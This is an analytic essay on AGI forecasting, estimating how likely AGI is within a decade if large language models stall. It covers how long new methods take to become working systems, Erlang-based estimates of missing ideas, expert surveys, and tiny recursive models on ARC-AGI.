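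If LLMs stalled because they hit a technical ceiling, it would be harder to believe that they already contain most of the cortex's method. Either Byrnes would seem more likely to be right about the difference between LLMs and the cortex, or the missing part would lie elsewhere in the brain. A stall caused by a chip shortage would not affect this question.

### The years since compute reached the scale of a lifetime

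GPT-3's training used about as much compute as the forecaster estimates a human brain uses in a lifetime, so by that estimate the richest developers have been able to train systems with a lifetime's worth of compute since 2020. The largest runs may now use several hundred lifetimes' worth. No system trained with one lifetime's worth has learned what a human learns.

How much this should count depends on what one expected. Somebody who in 2020 was 30% confident that lifetime compute was enough, and who thought researchers would then have a 10% chance of finding the method each year, would have put the chance of finding it within ten years at about 20%. Six years without success would be 53% likely if lifetime compute is enough, and certain if much more is needed. That person should therefore have lowered the 30% to 19%, and the chance of finding the method in the next ten years to 12%.

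One objection is that few people were trying other methods during these six years. Nearly all the large training runs went into LLMs, and a lifetime run has cost as little as $200,000 only since about 2025. Counting only 2025 and 2026 leaves the ten-year chance at about 17%. But if few people have been trying, 10% a year was probably too high. At 3% a year, the six years without success lower confidence only from 30% to 26%, but the chance of finding the method in the next ten years is just 7%. If neglect of other methods explains the lack of results, it should also lower the forecast.

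Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had criticised Cotra's report partly because he expected a new paradigm to make its calculations irrelevant. Alexander judges that none had appeared by 2026. He considers the largest break in the trend, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, too small to qualify. Six years is a short time to wait for a new paradigm, so this is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation.

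The 7%, 12% and 17% are chances of finding the method. The chances of AGI within ten years would be lower, because developing it would also take time.

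## How long a new method takes to become a working system

An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025 largely concerned how long development takes. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, and repeated the estimate three weeks later in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025). She expects another paradigm to replace LLMs eventually, but thinks that even one discovered soon would be extremely unlikely to get from conception to AGI within seven years. Her standard for AGI is stricter than most, requiring a system to learn from as few examples as a person does and make mistakes as rarely.

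### Seven years, or more than forty

Byrnes also expects LLMs to fall short, but he thought Bouchard was far too confident. He pointed out that in 2018 LLMs were little more than a paper or two, and no AI could pass an eighth-grade science test. Seven years later there were 40,000 papers about LLMs, and they could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would have sounded absurd as a prediction in 2018. Byrnes suggested starting from roughly even odds that a new paradigm gets from obscure papers to AGI within seven years. He later said that if Bouchard had written "<20%" he wouldn't have bothered replying. The two figures are compatible if the 20% also includes the chance that nobody finds the method in time, though he didn't say so.

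Bouchard answered that LLMs were still not AGI after those seven years, so they couldn't show that seven years is enough. Most people who think LLMs will become AGI expected it to take another two to seven years, or nine to fourteen in total. She also cited two much longer gaps, the 41 years from backpropagation to AlexNet and the 73 years from the first theory of neural networks to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

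Her dates are nearly right. AlexNet won its competition in 2012, not 2011, so the first gap is 42 years. The 1970 work on backpropagation described a general way to calculate derivatives, and researchers began using it widely in neural networks later.

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First mathematical model of a neural network, 1943 | AlphaGo, 2016 | 73 |
| Backpropagation, 1970 | AlexNet, 2012 | 42 |
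| Wide use of backpropagation, 1986 | AlexNet, 2012 | 26 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | AlphaGo, 2016 | 4 |
| Transformer, 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 |
| OpenAI's first GPT model, 2018 | GPT-4, 2023 | 5 |
| OpenAI's first GPT model, 2018 | The LLMs of 2025 | 7 |

AlphaGo took 73 years to develop if counted from the first model of a neuron, or four if counted from the first deep network to beat its rivals decisively. The longer gaps include decades when computers were weak and few people worked on neural networks, while the shorter ones leave out the earlier research that made them possible. Every row ends with a system that falls short of AGI, so none shows the full time needed to develop AGI.

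Bouchard thought researchers' own plans were a better guide. Yann LeCun published a roadmap to human-level AI in 2022 and said in 2024 that reaching it would take "at least a decade and probably much more". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also published a plan in 2022. He gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, though understanding it may not mean having built it, and said he and his colleagues would probably miss that date. Byrnes replied that inventors can also be too pessimistic. Wilbur Wright flew two years after guessing that powered flight was 50 years away.

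Late in the exchange, their disagreement turned out to be smaller than it had seemed. Byrnes accepted that a line of research takes much longer than seven years to get from its *first* obscure paper to superintelligence. He disputed only how long it takes from the *last* obscure paper, after which the results are too impressive to ignore. So the two agree that development takes a long time when measured from the first statement of a method, but they disagree about how much of that time may already have passed.

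Bouchard said her confidence came from an intuition about the pace of AI progress. She also said it is basically unknowable whether somebody has already conceived the right paradigm. That is reasonable, but hard to reconcile with a probability below 0.1%.

### What a new method could reuse

Byrnes argued that a new paradigm could develop faster than past ones did, because researchers now have far more compute, better software and many more experts in running large computations. Another participant objected that people have optimised most of this for LLMs, and that by the same reasoning, someone in 2020 could have pointed to all the engineering behind Google searches and concluded that LLMs would be quick to build. Byrnes replied that the cloud computing tools of 2010–2015 did later help deep learning.

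| Resource | What most new methods could use | What developers might have to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Cheap arithmetic, memory and power | Chip features that suit transformers |
| Software | Tools for storing data and running jobs on many machines | Code that gets the most out of one kind of chip for one kind of network |
| Data | Raw text, images and video, if the method learns from them | Ratings and worked solutions that people wrote for LLMs |
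| People | Engineers who can run very large computations | Rules of thumb about model size and training settings |

Bouchard accepted that general-purpose software would carry over but doubted that software for deep learning would help much outside it. She also noted that PyTorch, one of Byrnes's examples, had its first public release in 2017, so the developers of early LLMs did not have to wait for it. Byrnes had meant that such tools are much better now.

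A new method that had to start without LLM-specific engineering would need more compute at first. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay that he says is outside his expertise, Byrnes guesses that a hasty first version of a program can need about 20 times as much compute as one tuned to its hardware. That would hurt a small laboratory. It would be less serious for a company with LLM data centres, because compute that triples every year grows 20-fold in under three years, so the company could run an untuned method at about the scale of a well-tuned one from three years earlier.

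In the same essay, Byrnes compares the roughly $43,000 that OpenAI paid to train its LLM GPT-2 in 2019 with the $73 cost of a recent replication that performs as well, about 600 times less. Byrnes tentatively splits this reduction into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning and 8 from better data. A method unrelated to LLMs could count only on the cheaper hardware, though one that learned from text could also use much of the better data. That could be a big advantage if, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), data explains a large fraction of the progress that forecasters credit to algorithms.

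Bouchard also worried about the cost of experiments. She cited an estimate, which she called common but very uncertain, that the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. Only the world's largest supercomputers match that, and most researchers with an untested idea cannot use one. Carlsmith's best guess is a thousandth of that estimate, which would make the problem much smaller.

### Where the five years before ChatGPT went

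Scott Alexander gives a more specific argument for a short development time in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He accepts that it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but says most of that time was spent scaling up, which nobody would have to repeat. He argues that if somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute for a brain-sized model.

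The dates only partly fit this. GPT-3, released in 2020, used more than ten thousand times as much compute as the largest model in the paper that introduced the transformer. So scaling was rapid, but it accounts for about three of the five years between that paper and ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after GPT-3, after developing chat training. During the first three years, researchers were also finding out whether scaling worked.

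A remark by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, also counts against Alexander. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of an interview, he thinks that "with full hindsight" a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in 2018 or 2019. If so, the world had enough computers several years before ChatGPT but lacked the know-how. Developers of a new method would have the computers too, but they would still have to learn how to make the method work.

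Research on efficiency is more favourable to Alexander. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed important innovations one at a time in small experiments and could explain less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that innovations they didn't test add less than another tenfold. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of the work, attributes most of the total to innovations whose benefit grows with compute, mainly the transformer. This suggests that one good idea and a great deal of compute contributed more to efficiency than the many later refinements. A successor to the transformer whose benefit also grows with compute could use today's data centres immediately.

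But the same property would make the successor hard to recognise. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that many past improvements to LLMs helped more at larger scale. A new method of this kind might look no better than an LLM in the tests a small group can afford, so companies would have little reason to invest in it.

Existing data centres might therefore save two or three of the five years it took to get from the transformer to a popular chatbot, but AGI has already taken longer than that. Reasoning models came seven years after the transformer, and LLMs are still not AGI after nine. If they became AGI in 2028, that would be eleven years after the transformer. A successor that needed half as long would take five or six years. Two years seems plausible for a small addition to LLMs but very fast for a new architecture, and ten years would not be surprising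 for a method that can reuse little besides the chips.

### Old papers and sudden arrivals

Much of the development time for a successor to LLMs may already have passed. Byrnes suggested that somebody may have discovered the successor ten or more years ago, since people have long been working on dozens of other approaches. Bouchard thought this was possible but uncertain. She had suggested earlier that whoever wrote a paper on such a method probably couldn't get funding and was now working on LLMs.

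Byrnes is right that this possibility deserves some weight. But a method that has gone ten years without impressive results has itself developed slowly, and it could easily need another ten. Most of the other approaches must also be wrong or insufficient, because there are so many of them and some contradict each other.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the 2025 essay that started the dispute about AGI without LLMs, he expects a brain-like method to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in zero to two years. He guesses this would take up to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in the *AI 2027* scenario. LLMs became useful early because they imitate human writing, but he thinks the same imitation makes it hard for them to go much further. A brain-like system would have to work everything out from scratch, so its developers would have to solve nearly all the hard problems before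 it did anything an LLM can't. He can't think of any obstacle beyond that point that would still keep it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work.

One critic in the comments suggested that the first working version of the method might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that closing that gap would take years. The critic also expected people to combine early versions with LLMs, which would make them useful well before they were finished. The critic added that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress, since the core of a modern LLM can be explained in 30 pages but still took years to develop. Another reader argued that evolution built the brain in small steps, each of them useful, so an incomplete copy should work to some extent. A third disagreed, arguing that if you copy a modern steam engine piece by piece, it may not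 run at all until you add the last piece.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games, went from roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player to better than the best in about 25 hours of training. But researchers had already spent many years getting earlier Go programs through the human range. So a finished method can pass human level in a day but takes much longer to develop. Byrnes's estimate of two years looks too short as a central estimate, mostly because developers would have good reason to use a half-finished method alongside LLMs.

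Even if Byrnes is right that AGI would arrive suddenly, it need not arrive soon, and his own guess for the whole wait is "probably 5–25 years". His claim matters more for what we can conclude from a lack of visible progress. If he is right, seeing nothing impressive from other methods by the end of 2034 would not rule out AGI by the end of 2036, but if his critics are right, it nearly would.

### Development times of two, five and ten years

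Suppose researchers have a 3% chance each year of finding a method good enough for AGI. Lindy's law gives about a 10% chance of a transformer-sized advance in the coming year, so 3% is roughly right if one in three such advances is enough. Assuming nobody has found the method yet, the chance of AGI within ten years is 22% if turning the method into a working system takes two years (1 − 0.97⁸), 14% if it takes five and zero if it takes ten.

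The zero holds only if nobody has found the method yet. If development takes ten years, a method first described in 2019 would become AGI in 2029. One can allow for such cases by assuming that researchers also had some chance of finding the method in each past year. Only years within the development time count, because an earlier discovery would already have produced AGI.

| Development time | Nobody has found it yet | Past chance of 1.5% a year | Past chance of 3% a year |
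|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 22% | 24% | 26% |
| 5 years | 14% | 20% | 26% |
| 10 years | 0% | 14% | 26% |

In the last column, the development time makes no difference. A longer development time rules out more future discoveries, but it also means that more past discoveries could still be developing into AGI, and the two effects cancel exactly. The middle column is probably more realistic, because in the past compute was scarcer and few people were looking for alternatives to LLMs.

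So a long development time justifies a very low forecast only if the forecaster is also confident that the right idea doesn't exist yet. That confidence alone doesn't justify Bouchard's estimate. Even if nobody has found the method, a 3% chance of finding it each year, followed by five years of development, gives a 6% chance of AGI within seven years. To get below 0.1% at that rate, she would have to believe there is less than a 2% chance that development takes five years or less.

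## What forecasters and researchers say when asked

The 3% a year in the last calculation depends on guesses about how often large advances happen and how many of them would be enough for AGI. Some people have instead given a probability or a date directly. Few of these figures are for AGI after a stall, so most need converting before they can be compared.

### A breakthrough rate of 8% a year

In 2025 one forecaster suggested "maybe like 8%/yr" for a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two, once developers had scaled it up and tinkered with it. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers, only faster and more cheaply. (The 8% a year in the forecast paced by compute was for AGI itself, by any route.)

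The forecaster had once given AGI a double-digit chance of arriving in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, partly because companies might have reached it just by moving resources into reinforcement learning on programming tasks. By 2025 that looked unlikely to be enough. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes a similar change of mind. An eight-hour time horizon had seemed possible by that summer, but progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. The forecaster still gave the old route some chance. Someone who in 2020 expected chatbots to become popular might likewise have given up by mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released.

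At 8% a year, the chance of such a breakthrough is 34% in five years and 57% in ten. If development then takes one or two years, the chance of superhuman coders is 22–28% within five years and 49–53% within ten. An AI that programs better than anyone might still be some way from AGI.

These figures are also only partly about other routes. The forecaster's examples were online learning (another name for continual learning) and "neuralese", in which a model reasons in its own internal numbers instead of words. Developers could add either to an LLM. The forecaster didn't say how much of the 8% belongs to methods that would replace LLMs. If a quarter does, the annual rate is 2%, and the chance that such a method turns up at least two years before the end of the decade is 15%. If half does, the chance is 28%.

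The 8% figure looks reasonable for LLMs and their descendants together. Chat training arrived in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. If advances of that size keep coming every two years, 8% a year means that about one in six of them leads to superhuman coders. That is close to the one in eight chance of AGI that Laplace's rule gives after six advances that fell short, and superhuman coding is an easier target than AGI.

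One reply gave a far lower estimate of about 0.3% a year for 2025–2027, or 0.9% over the three years, compared with 22% at the forecaster's rate. The person who wrote it doubted that developers could quickly build such breakthroughs into working systems, because doing so would probably require changing the architecture. But they did expect breakthroughs eventually, and said that these and cheaper compute were why their median for AGI was not in the second half of the century. They expected new kinds of hardware to keep making compute cheaper until it approaches the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. That limit is about 6.5 orders of magnitude away, and today's kind of chip might cover 2.3 of those, a factor of 200. This person and the forecaster seem to disagree mostly about development time, so the gap between them over a whole decade is smaller than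 it looks from the three-year figures.

### How many ideas are missing

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram Demski, makes a more general case for a low estimate. He argues that a very strong mind needs many separate algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through a long, wide search, with rich feedback on how well each design set up a brain that could learn. He thinks people have found few such ideas, and the ones they have found don't impress him. He doesn't take the success of LLMs as strong evidence that they contain the rest, because they do poorly on truly novel tasks, need far more data than people do, and do much less with their knowledge than a person who had it could.

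He cares whether a system can arrive at ideas by itself, even ideas that others already have. He thinks children work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it, and that LLMs don't learn like this.

*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, an earlier essay by Benson-Tilsen, gives examples of the kind of idea he means, such as search, probability distributions and gradient descent (improving a network through many small adjustments). In it he also reluctantly puts the probability of AGI at 3–10% in the next 10–15 years or so and 40–45% in the 45 years after that, with a median of around 2075. He calls these "butt-numbers", and says the first would be lower if he hadn't allowed for the chance that his overall picture is wrong.

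The first range works out to between 0.2% a year (3% over 15 years) and 1% a year (10% over ten years). For the following 45 years, the rate is 1.2–1.5% a year. He expects a higher rate later because AI still seems to lack some ideas, which might be only a couple of decades away, and because people seem distracted at the moment.

Benson-Tilsen's forecast needs less adjustment for an LLM stall than most, because he already thinks that LLMs lack most of what AGI needs. A stall might still push his dates back, because he expected LLMs to earn enough to prevent an AI winter (a collapse in funding and interest), and he says his median would be later if he thought one more likely.

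For a proper model, he suggests starting from a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes how long it takes to collect a certain number of discoveries when they arrive at random but at a steady average rate. If *k* ideas are missing and one arrives every *g* years on average, the chance of having all of them within *T* years is

$$P = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{(T/g)^i}{i!}\, e^{-T/g}$$

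He doesn't fill in any numbers. If one idea arrives every five years on average, the results are:

| Ideas still missing | All found within 5 years | All found within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 0.005% |

Nobody knows which row is right, so a forecaster has to average over them, and nearly all of the resulting probability comes from the top rows. Somebody who gives a 15% chance that two ideas are enough, and otherwise expects to need ten, ends up at about 9% for ten years, near the top of Benson-Tilsen's range. So a forecaster who thinks AGI probably needs many more ideas will still end up with at least a few per cent, unless they are very confident that one or two won't be enough.

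Carl Shulman, who has written a lot about AI forecasting, argues that the chance of AGI per year must be unusually high now because AI compute is passing through orders of magnitude several times faster than it used to. Davidson's compute-based prior works similarly. Benson-Tilsen accepts this argument only if every necessary input is growing that fast. He thinks original thought about intelligence is growing more slowly, because many of the new researchers work on variations of existing ideas and because extra people barely speed up discoveries that have to come one after another.

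He also agrees that a big enough simulation of evolution would eventually produce AGI, but he expects the first attempts to produce basically nothing interesting. Shortcuts that save compute would probably also cut off some of the paths that real evolution used. If he is right, the 10⁴¹ FLOP of Cotra's evolution anchor would not be enough without some of the missing ideas.

### Whether one more piece would be enough

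People have proposed many ideas as the last missing piece. Benson-Tilsen mentions memory, self-play, continual learning and AI that does AI research, among others. He objects that one name can cover both a weak version of an idea and a very powerful one. For example, the program AlphaZero learned several board games through self-play, that is, by playing against itself. Children's play is also self-play in a sense, but he thinks it contains far more structure. A paper that announces continual learning may therefore contain only a weak version of it.

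One participant in the discussion under the debate took the opposite view, that frozen weights and the lack of a long-term memory explain almost everything LLMs do badly. They gave about a 52% chance that LLMs won't get better at acting on their own as they scale, and thought AGI would most likely arrive in the 2030s if LLMs do plateau. This is one of the few published forecasts explicitly conditional on a stall. Like the 20% estimate, it relies heavily on cheap compute at the scale of a brain.

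Benson-Tilsen answered that failing to see any other obstacle is no reason to think there isn't one. He writes in his essay that a bridge doesn't stand merely because nobody can think of what would make it fall. He seems right that failing to find an obstacle doesn't prove there is none, but a forecaster who has looked hard for a third obstacle without finding one should become somewhat more confident that there are only two.

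Demski gave the debate's most direct answer to the idea that many things are missing. Benson-Tilsen understands him to put about 50% on a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. An audience member had compared the search for AGI to whack-a-mole, in which fixing one flaw in LLMs only reveals the next. Demski replied that AI researchers have unlimited retries and don't need a theory that covers every flaw in advance. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AGI requires a complete theory of intelligence. But it doesn't shorten the wait much, because each retry takes time and the table is already based on unlimited retries.

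He also argued that LLMs don't have to overcome every weakness, as long as they become good enough to take over the research themselves. If they stall before reaching that point, AGI can't come about this way.

His third argument was about data. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a person encounters, transformer-based models reached about the level of GPT-2 with some changes to the architecture and repeated passes over the same text. Demski had believed that LLMs were bound to need vastly more data than people, but this result changed his mind. Benson-Tilsen considers data a side issue. If a model reached the level of GPT-4 on ten times as much text as a well-read person reads in 50 years, he would find it very strange and shorten his timeline somewhat. He would shorten it much more if a model came up with interesting concepts on its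 own.

### Few ideas, but no date

Thane Ruthenis thinks LLMs will fall short for much the same reasons, but expects a far shorter wait. His bear case for LLMs, from March 2025, put AGI 5–15 years away, based on how many new ideas seemed to be missing and how big each looked. He didn't think there were many, and couldn't see AGI taking 50 years without an international ban or a global catastrophe. Ruthenis probably has the top three rows of the table in mind, and Benson-Tilsen mostly the bottom two.

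That September, commenting on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis still gave around a 20% chance that LLMs would scale up to something transformative or catastrophic, but he was surer than ever that they would not become AGI. His forecast of 5–15 years is therefore mostly about other methods, and would change little if LLMs stalled. However, he had made an exception in the bear case for the possibility that AI would solve mathematics, and said he didn't know what would follow from that. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis reported this autumn, if correct, brings that possibility closer.

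One reader who gave about 70% to Ruthenis's overall picture didn't see where his date came from. This reader thought it plausible that AGI would take decades and said it might need more than one breakthrough. Another suggested that many small improvements to LLMs might eventually add up to AGI. Ruthenis replied that human technology doesn't progress this way, since nobody invented the airplane by gradually improving carriages.

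A third reader thought most technologies do progress through many small improvements. Programmers competing to train a small LLM as fast as possible had made training 15 times faster through 21 innovations, which affected nearly every part of the system. Even the switch to the transformer less than doubled the pace at which language models improved. Ruthenis expected a breakthrough to lead to human extinction within a year by default, and the reader estimated that progress would have to speed up about eightfold for this to happen.

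Both sides can cite examples. If AI advances through many small improvements from many sources, as the third reader argues, a new method is unlikely to take over suddenly, but LLMs are also less likely to stall.

### Toby Ord's broad timeline

The philosopher Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, has criticised forecasters for treating AI research as hill-climbing, in which researchers make small changes to the current design and keep those that help. AI can already do a good deal of this, but he thinks research also involves spotting the important conceptual problems and sometimes inventing a new architecture. His examples of rare creative ideas are connectionism (the idea that intelligence can come from networks of simple units) and the idea that intelligence is a form of compression.

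Ord makes the same point about mathematics. Until the 20th century, mathematicians spent about half their time on numerical calculation. Calculators took that over, and software later took over most routine algebra. AI may now do the same with proofs. But Ord is more impressed by somebody who creates a new field, as Claude Shannon did with information theory, and he said in July 2026 that AI had not yet shown it could do this. Finding a new AI paradigm is more like creating a field than proving a theorem, so AI that is excellent at proofs and programming might help with it less than people expect. Ord also allows that AI research might be mostly hill-climbing, in which case progress could be explosive.

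Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay Ord wrote in March 2026, gives his own forecast for transformative AI. He defines this loosely as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, and that doubles the pace of science and technology. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100, and he puts about one in five on the first five years. These figures imply an annual rate for each period:

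| Years from March 2026 | Cumulative chance at the end | Annual rate, if it has not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 10% | 3.5% |
| 3–5 | 20% | 5.7% |
| 5–12 | 50% | 6.5% |
| 12–100 | 90% | 1.8% |

The last row is the most relevant to this question. Ord thinks that if scaling hasn't delivered extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, AGI may need further conceptual breakthroughs. In most of the futures that row covers, then, the present approach has probably stalled. At 1.8% a year, the chance of transformative AI in the following ten years is about 17%. The true figure is probably higher for the first decade of that period and lower towards the end, because Ord's curve slopes downwards.

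The same calculation gives a much higher number for Kokotajlo. According to Forethought, he forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, putting 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on anything later. If such AI hadn't arrived by January 2033, the chance of it arriving in the following four years would be 13 out of the remaining 37 points, or 35%, which is about 10% a year. But his later dates mostly reflect slower progress along the same route, so this is weak evidence about a stall.

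Ord gives such a wide interval mainly because well-informed people disagree so much. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to think that many of their peers are very unlikely to understand the question better than they do. That is a good reason to be wary of both 0.1% and 60% as estimates for other routes, but a weaker reason to choose any particular figure in between.

### Surveys, and how fast the answers change

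In 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of AI experts in which 76% doubted that scaling up current AI approaches would lead to AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics. The panel didn't ask them what would work instead, or when.

The best-known surveys about dates have the opposite limitation. Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of researchers who had presented work at top AI conferences to forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Some respondents were asked instead when machines could fully automate every human occupation, and their combined forecast was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. The two questions seem to describe nearly the same event, yet the medians are 69 years apart.

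One can still try to estimate an annual rate from these forecasts. Between 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, the rate is 2.9%, which gives a 25% chance over ten years. For the question about occupations, the rate is 0.7%, which gives 7% over ten years. If most researchers already doubted in 2023 that scaling would be enough, these are largely forecasts about methods that include something new. This is a big assumption, because different people answered the question about scaling, two years later. Someone who expects AGI to come from LLMs plus one or two new ingredients could also have given any of these answers.

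The date surveys do show how strongly opinion depends on LLMs. Grace and colleagues had asked the same question in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. By the next year, the forecasts had shortened by about 30%, according to Forethought. Within five years, the average expected wait for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5.

Expert opinion can also reverse within months. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls recording a video about why so many experts had longer timelines than a year earlier, only for another large shift to be under way by the time he published it. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. If good news about LLMs shortens timelines this quickly, a stall would presumably lengthen them just as fast, which makes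 today's medians a poor guide to what the same people would say after one.

### Dates from people who doubt language models

Forecasters who already doubt that LLMs will become AGI have less to revise. Their estimates differ both in what they refer to and in when they made them:

| Person | What the estimate is for | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen | AGI that changes the world as humanity did | 3–10% in 10–15 years; median around 2075 |
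| Ruthenis | AGI, by a method other than scaling LLMs | 5–15 years from 2025 |
| Byrnes | Superintelligence by a brain-like method | Probably 5–25 years from 2025 |
| LeCun | Human-level AI | In 2024, at least a decade and probably much more |
| Sutton | Understanding intelligence | In 2022, a 25% chance by 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as well and as quickly as a person | In 2025, a median of 2032 |

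Patel's forecast only partly belongs in the table. He doubts that LLMs can do much ordinary office work without continual learning, but a solution to that problem might well be an improved LLM, so his date may not apply to a stall.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar range in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He said that a system able to learn as well as a human, and to become superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away. He runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that hopes to build such a system, so he has a reason to believe it can be built before his investors lose patience. LeCun also has an alternative to promote, and left Meta in late 2025 to found a company around it. But he was still at Meta when he gave the cautious date in the table, and a founder would normally gain from an earlier one. Sutton's date is for a plan that he and his colleagues were pursuing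 themselves. Benson-Tilsen declares a different kind of interest, saying that he argues against early AGI partly because he worries that people who want to make AI safe concentrate too much on plans for the next ten years.

The ranges give a rough idea of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. If the probability is spread evenly over each range, about two-thirds of Ruthenis's falls by then, as does 40% of Sutskever's and a third of Byrnes's. But no one's range covers every date they think possible. If each range holds 80% of the person's probability and the rest falls later, the chances drop to about 55%, 33% and 26%. LeCun's and Benson-Tilsen's would be much lower.

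Three of these people gave ranges that begin at five years, but none has published a calculation that leads to five. The investor Paul Graham noticed in 2025 that AI insiders believe AGI needs several new discoveries, and also believe that these will arrive because past ones did. If many of them reason this way, their forecasts are not independent, because they all rest on one argument, which has the same weaknesses as Alexander's.

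Forecasters also influence each other's estimates. Benson-Tilsen was reluctant to publish his numbers partly because others might defer to them. Demski admits that his views depend heavily on whom he has talked to most recently. His median for superintelligence is decades away after he talks with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after he talks with Kokotajlo. The commenter who called AGI in a decade or so a "cached belief" was making a similar point.

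## What research outside language models has shown

LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever each back a way of building AI that they expect to surpass today's LLMs. Researchers have published many results from such methods since 2025, so a forecaster doesn't have to rely on the founders' predicted dates. If one of these methods is going to produce AGI within ten years, it might already do something LLMs can't.

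### What an early sign would look like

AlexNet beat its rivals decisively at image recognition in 2012. In the paper that introduced it, the transformer set a record in machine translation with less training compute than the systems it beat. Nobody could have predicted ChatGPT from that result, but specialists could see at once that the transformer was better at a task they already cared about.

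Reasoning models are a more recent case. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old ones doesn't help much. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that LLMs without reasoning stayed poor at these puzzles however much text and compute went into them, and that OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first to do better, in late 2024. The puzzles therefore showed a real advance quickly, but it was an addition to LLMs, made by a company with a great deal of compute.

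A convincing early sign of a successor to LLMs would be a method that improves with more compute and beats the LLMs of its time on a test that wasn't chosen to suit it.

### Small networks that run in loops

The most publicised candidate of 2025 was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient. It has 27 million weights, about 1/25,000 as many as the LLM DeepSeek R1. HRM passes a puzzle through two small networks, one updating quickly and the other slowly, to produce a draft answer. It feeds the result back in for another round until a learned signal stops it, and doesn't write out its reasoning in words. Sapient described the design as inspired by the brain and reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1.

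ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, checked this claim in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM solved 32% of a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The first score is impressive for such a small model, but the brain-inspired part contributed little to it. When the testers replaced the two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score fell by only about five points. The repeated drafts mattered much more, since a single round of revision added 13 points.

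HRM also learned surprisingly little that carried over from one puzzle to another. It still reached 31% on the public puzzles when it was trained only on the examples from the test puzzles, without the 560 other puzzles that Sapient had used. It also identifies each puzzle by a label learned in training, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without being retrained.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) keeps the loop from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) but removes most of its other parts. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single network with 7 million weights that works on the question, its current answer and a set of internal notes. It revises the notes six times and then the answer once, and repeats this cycle up to 48 times. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 55% for HRM. A version of TRM with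 twice as many layers and fewer loops solved just under 80%.

Outside researchers have also made TRM look less remarkable. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) traces part of its score to running it on many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) points out that the advertised sizes leave out the table of puzzle labels, which has about 449 million weights. It also tests adding another level of looping to HRM, TRM and a third model, URM. The extra level gave no consistent benefit, but the researchers had so little compute that none of the versions solved many puzzles, and they leave the question open.

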